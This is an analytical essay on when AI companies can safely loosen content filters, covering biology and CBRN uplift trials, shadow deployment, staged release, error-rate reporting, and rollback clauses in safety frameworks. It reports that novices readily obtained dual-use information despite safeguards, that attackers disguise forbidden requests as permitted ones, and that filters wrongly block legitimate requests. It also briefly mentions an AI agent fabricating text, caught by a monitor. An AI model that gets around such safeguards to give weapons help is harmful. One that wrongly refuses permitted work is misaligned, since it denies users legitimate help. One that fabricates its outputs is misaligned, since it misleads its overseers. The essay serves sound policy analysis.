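*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

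Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain that difference. They also tended to get further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

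Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in the laboratory, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, which is also evidence that the safeguards did little. The trial was small. Ten people without science backgrounds did all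 the written tests, alternating between AI and no AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) instead tested planning in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with limited technical training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used an unreleased AI model. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if AI raised a score by at least 10% of its range, and by more than chance would explain, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one.

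Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then added safety training and stronger filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

Deciding the threshold first is the best feature of this design, because a company can't choose what counts after seeing the results. But the test is demanding and could easily miss a real effect that showed up in only one of the two kinds of planning. Amazon used its retest to check that new safeguards worked. A company could run the same test every year with the safeguards off to see whether it still needs them.

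Reflection AI's own trial was much weaker. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show that, because nobody in it worked without AI. The average is also a poor measure of risk when the danger comes from the few who succeed. If none of ten people produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

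These trials suggest that AI helps novices a lot with knowledge and analysis but had not, by mid-2025, helped them nearly as much with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also calls the evidence mixed and says AI may help scientists from neighboring fields by filling gaps in their knowledge. None of the four trials tested such scientists. The review cites a finding that the latest models can give accurate instructions for making live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier. A company therefore could not use the 2025 laboratory results to justify loosening the biology filter on a model released at the end of 2026.

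Companies have relied on less evidence to tighten restrictions. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Such trials often had only eight to ten participants at the time. Requiring less evidence to tighten a restriction than to loosen it may be right when the harm could be catastrophic, but a company that does so should state how much evidence it would need for each.

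### Run a looser filter silently

A company can test a filter much faster by running a looser one alongside it, a method called shadow deployment. The current filter still decides what users see, while the looser one only records what it would have allowed. Experts then read a sample of the requests on which the two filters disagree. They can also have the model answer those requests without sending the answers to users, which provides some of the evidence that blocking would otherwise prevent them from collecting.

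Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new classifier this way on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation. Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours of attacks. The new classifier appears harder to get past even though it blocks less.

A shadow run can also catch mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect text that an AI agent had fabricated. On its first live run, it wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field as a sign of fabrication. The developers fixed the error that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This shows that the false alarms had stopped, but not that the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

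Suppose a company's current content filter and a looser one disagree on 10 million requests a month, and experts read a random 3,000 of those requests and find none harmful. If 0.1% of the requests were harmful, a sample that size would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10 million is still 10,000, so the looser filter might let through up to that many harmful requests a month.

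For a rule about election questions, that could be enough to decide. Suppose a harmful answer, such as a wrong voting date, does as much damage as 100 wrongful refusals. Then 10,000 harmful answers, the worst case that fits the sample, would do as much damage as a million wrongful refusals, while loosening the filter would prevent nearly 10 million. Loosening would clearly be better, and the company can correct a wrong date when someone reports it.

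The same sample can't show whether a restriction on pandemic weapons is still warranted, because a single harmful answer out of the 10,000 might contribute to millions of deaths. The table shows how many requests experts would have to read, without finding a harmful one, to justify loosening a restriction at 95% confidence.

| Damage from one harmful answer, in wrongful refusals | Harmful rate at which loosening breaks even | Clean sample needed |
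|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

For the worst dangers, a company can show that a restriction is unnecessary only by showing that the answers would give an attacker no extra help. It can't do this by counting harmful requests, because collecting 3 billion requests at 10 million a month would take 25 years. If an explanation of how vaccines work is no use to someone making a weapon, the number of weapon makers who ask for one doesn't matter. The evidence that an answer is no use to them comes from uplift trials and comparisons with other tools.

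Expert readers also make mistakes. If they recognize only half of the harmful requests, the upper limit in the example doubles to 20,000. Such requests can be very hard to recognize in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request from those scientists might have looked much like one from a poisoner, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

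### Loosen in stages, with a trigger for going back

A shadow run uses requests from people who expect the current filter. People will ask different things once a company loosens it, so the next step is a limited release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 by releasing its four sizes in stages, and AI companies now do it through programs for verified users. A company could also give the looser filter to a random 1% of accounts. It should say in advance what would make it restore the old filter, such as two confirmed cases in which the model gave an attacker serious help that the old filter would have blocked.

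This works better when the harm is common. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests in the example are harmful, a 1% release will let through about 100. A company that notices one in 20 would expect to find five, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. But if only 100 of the 10 million are harmful, the 1% release will include about one, and the company will probably never notice it. A trial in which the company finds no harm is therefore good evidence against common misuse but weak evidence against rare disasters.

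If a company first loosens a filter for verified users, a year without incidents is weak evidence for loosening it for everyone, because verified users are less likely than the public to misuse the model. The company should also set a date for deciding on the next stage. Otherwise, a trial that has only a trigger for restoring the filter could end only in tightening.

### Publish both error rates and appoint an advocate

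When a company publishes figures for only one kind of error, outsiders can't tell whether it improved the filter or just moved the threshold. For example, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks without giving a figure for harmful requests that the new filter missed.

Reflection AI reported that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in its test and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The company also found that reducing one kind of error during training increased the other. One stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage restored most of the answers to harmless requests but lost about half of the gain in refusals.

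Companies should publish false-positive rates by subject and level of expertise, because an average can hide the people who are worst affected. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of expert-level ones.

Neither error rate measures how much a wrongful block harms the user. *RAW* suggests that companies estimate this from their logs by comparing similar prompts, some refused and some answered, and checking whether the user was still in the conversation at the third turn. This is a rough measure, since a user who leaves may have given up or found the answer somewhere else.

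Someone also has to use the numbers. Retrospective review failed in government partly because nobody had a strong reason to push for it. An AI company could create that reason by paying someone to argue against wrongful blocks. That person would have access to the blocked requests and the right to demand a written decision from whoever renews the restriction. Anthropic already invites security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. A similar program would reward people for looking for wrongful blocks.

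An advocate whose bonus depends on sales might argue against every restriction, and one who reports to the head of the safety team might be easy to ignore, so it would be better for the advocate to report to somebody outside both departments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one such outside body. Anthropic says its policy has let the trust approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports since April 2026. Those reviewers could also examine wrongful blocks.

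### What safety frameworks say about lowering safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks cover adding safeguards in far more detail than removing them. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". If "robust" means blocking more, the promise is a ratchet, because it rules out loosening the restrictions. If it means harder to get past, Anthropic can keep the promise while its classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, as happened in December 2025.

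The clearest terms for lowering safeguards depend on what rivals do. In a footnote added in 2024 and quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would still acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

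Both clauses let a company loosen its safeguards because someone else has made the world more dangerous. Neither covers cases where a fear turned out to be exaggerated.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, and turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The rewrite didn't lower any safeguard already in use. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, says the policy had always allowed such revisions, although people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

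Anthropic had also loosened smaller rules. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its safety tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed work. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that its security standard had to cover. All these changes relaxed rules that burdened Anthropic itself, so its own staff could explain what was wrong with them. A biologist whose requests are blocked is not part of the discussions about whether to relax the restriction.

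Some AI laws include ways to roll back their own rules. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission take a use of AI off the list of high-risk systems if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection. The Commission must also consider every year whether to change that list and the list of banned practices. Utah's 2024 AI law, which mainly requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI, was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. Neither law's provision would make a company reconsider a filter it chose to adopt. Proposals for companies to revisit their own restrictions are rarer, though Hugh Zhang made one in 2019 when he asked OpenAI to commit to a release date for GPT-2.

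### Attackers adapt

Test results go out of date. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a classifier's decisions get worse as people use a system differently and attackers learn to get around the classifier. A looser filter that passed a shadow test in March may not be safe in September. This is a reason to repeat the tests, but not always a reason to keep the restriction. If attackers have learned to evade a filter and honest users still run into it, the filter does less good than before but causes them just as much trouble.

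Attackers can also learn from what a company publishes: very little from an overall error rate, but more from the exact line between blocked and allowed requests. Anthropic has published long lists of what its cybersecurity filter should block and allow. These help honest users understand what is allowed, but an attacker can use them to disguise a forbidden request as the nearest permitted one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general rules and error rates, and show the test questions only to outside auditors.

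Attackers can also exploit a stated condition for ending a restriction. If a company promises to drop a filter after six months without an incident, an attacker can wait until the filter is gone. Conditions based on uplift are harder to exploit, because an attacker can't easily make a dangerous answer look useless in a well-run trial.

### When the harm can't be undone

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue for a bias toward keeping restrictions. A company can loosen an unnecessary restriction later, but it can't undo a pandemic that loosening one helped cause. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Developing it is permanent and waiting isn't, so waiting can be right even if developing it now looks worthwhile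 on average.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that loosening a restriction is safe and brings total benefits of 10, including 1 in the first year, and a 10% chance that it leads to a permanent loss of 50. Loosening now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Now suppose the company could find out within a year whether loosening is safe. If it waits and loosens the restriction only if that is safe, it gives up the first year's benefit but avoids the loss entirely. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, about twice that of loosening now.

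The objection is therefore correct for dangers like pandemic weapons, and a company that keeps such a restriction for longer than the average harm would justify isn't necessarily trying to avoid blame. But the advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the company learns. If it waits a year and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble but has lost a year's benefit, so the expected value falls from 4 to 3.1. A company that relies on this argument should run uplift trials while it waits.

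Keeping a restriction can also do permanent harm. If a filter delays research on a treatment, some patients will die before the treatment is available, as patients did while regulators delayed approving drugs. Those deaths are likely to be fewer than a pandemic would cause, but a test of whether the restriction is still warranted should count them.

The objection also applies to only a small part of what AI companies block. It doesn't justify a filter on election questions, since a company can correct a bad answer or bring the filter back. Companies could let restrictions on election answers expire unless someone renews them. A restriction on pandemic weapons would stay in force after its expiry date, but the company would have to publish the latest uplift results and have a named executive sign the decision to keep it.
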